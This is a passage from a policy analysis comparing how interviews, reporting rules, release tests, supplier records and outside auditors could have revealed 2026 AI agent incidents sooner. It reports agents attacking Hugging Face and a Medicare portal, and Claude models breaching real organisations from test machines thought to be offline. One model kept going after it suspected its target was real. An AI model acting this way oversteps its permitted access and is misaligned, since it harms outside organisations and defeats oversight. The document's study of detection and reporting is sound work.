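Interviews could have revealed the warning signs in late May or June, because people inside OpenAI had seen them. The questions Wasil and colleagues proposed come fairly close to the right one, but it would be even better to ask, "Has a model done anything in a test lately that surprised you?"

If ten of 300 researchers had seen the message board, BIS would have a 19 percent chance of interviewing at least one of them by picking six researchers at random. If all ten were in a 40-person group that worked on hacking tests, and BIS picked its six from that group, the chance would be about 85 percent.

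The wiki attack is the strongest case for interviews. If Reuters' sources are right, several employees knew about it while the company said nothing publicly. A written questionnaire would have gone through the executives who, according to those employees, wanted them to keep quiet. An interview would have given the employees a chance to speak, though some might have been too afraid to take it.

Interviews couldn't have revealed Anthropic's breaches before 23 July, because nobody at the company knew about them, but they might have revealed the underlying weakness. Anthropic has said that checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner. If BIS had known to ask, a researcher could have told it in April that nobody was doing these things.

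### Release tests and supplier records

A pre-release test would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so OpenAI would have had no reason to submit it under a voluntary system. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but it ran with reduced safeguards during the attack. The agent in the Medicare breach was also internal.

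Two of the three Claude models in Anthropic's incidents, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, were products. A release test wouldn't have uncovered a past breach by either, but it could have shown whether a model stops when it realises its target is real. Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 suspected it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. The third model, an internal research version, stopped. Anthropic is right to be cautious about drawing conclusions from three different incidents, but CAISI could run the same situation hundreds of times.

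CAISI would have to be careful, because government testers also use models with safeguards removed. Anthropic and Irregular both thought their test machines were offline. A government laboratory that made the same mistake could also cause an incident.

Records from chip sellers and cloud providers would have shown nothing useful. A chip does much the same work whether an agent is solving a practice problem or attacking a real company, and neither Commerce scheme collects information about what agents are doing. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and reported it, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Reports from victims are therefore useful but would have missed most of these incidents.

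### Outside auditors

Outside experts investigated the Hugging Face attack only afterwards. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune (2026)). That excluded the warning signs of May and June and the Medicare breach of 18 June, which OpenAI had recorded by the time METR published its findings on 26 August.

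METR has since asked for much more access. It wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents, The Decoder reports. An evaluator with this access in May could have heard about the message board from the team that saw it.

Anthropic's case shows that involving an outside firm isn't enough. Irregular's job was to test Claude, not to audit Anthropic's controls. It provided the environment where the breaches happened, and it didn't notice them either.

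The narrow audit in the White House accord would have worked surprisingly well here, because Anthropic intended its test machines to have no internet access. An auditor who tried to open a web page from one of them in April would have discovered within a minute that it was connected.

The earliest dates on which an agency could have known, with the right question and full cooperation, are roughly these:

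| Tool | Did the proposal cover such incidents? | Hugging Face | Anthropic's breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly survey, answered in March | Probably not | March 2027 | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Quarterly rule | Possibly | 14 August | 14 August | 14 August or 14 November |
| Five-day notice | MIRI's version, probably | 31 May for the first warning, 25 July for the attack | 29 July | 17 August |
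| Quarterly interviews | Fairly well | Late May for the first warning | 24 July | Mid-August |
| Pre-release test | No | Never | Never | Never |
| Supplier reports | No | Never | Never | Never |
| Auditor with full access | Yes, if the company allowed it | Late May for the first warning | April, by finding the open connection | Mid-August |
| What happened | | 21 July, with the public | 30 July, with the public | 10 September, Australia only |

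The dates for interviews and auditors are the most optimistic, because they assume the agency spoke to the right person or checked the right machine almost at once, and that auditors passed on what they found.

### Unnoticed and unreported incidents

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for up to 55 days and then unreported for another 29. A reporting duty could have shortened only the second period. Even if the duty had required a report within five days of discovery, a government would have learned of the breach about 60 days after it happened, instead of 84.

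The delay in disclosing Anthropic's breaches was almost entirely in noticing them. The company took three months or more to find some of them, then told the public within six days. OpenAI was also quick to disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack, announcing it a day after discovering it. But OpenAI had known about its agents' earlier behaviour and not passed that on. An agency would have most wanted to hear about that behaviour, because there was still time to prevent the attack.

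An agency can make a company look for incidents that the company doesn't yet know about and so can't report. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three breaches within two days of starting. The evidence had been in its records since April. If BIS had asked every developer in May when it last searched its test records for unauthorised internet access and what it found, Anthropic might have started its review two months earlier.

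Some searches take longer. OpenAI is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with around 7,000 dedicated processors, which costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, CAISI's annual budget would run out in less than 20 days. The company will have to do most of the searching itself, while officials check its method and perhaps repeat the search on a small sample.

A reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to search hard. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents since it started looking, and each disclosure brings bad publicity and possible legal trouble. A less careful developer has avoided both by leaving its records unread. BIS could reduce that advantage by requiring all developers to search on the same schedule and to state how many runs they searched.

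Developers also have to keep the records. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face attack, but by then the attack was three weeks old. While section 705 is in force, BIS could require developers to keep test records for a year as a matter of routine. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, storing 50 petabytes would cost:

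50,000 × $20 = $1 million a month

Companies that spend billions on computing could afford that, and they could probably delete or compress much of the data after a first search.

In 2026, developers found unnoticed incidents most quickly after learning of another incident. Anthropic started searching two days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in the review that followed the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had reported its 5 July discovery within five days, an official could have warned the other developers on 10 July, without naming OpenAI, to check whether their test machines could reach the internet. Anthropic could then have found its own breaches and told the affected organisations almost two weeks sooner.
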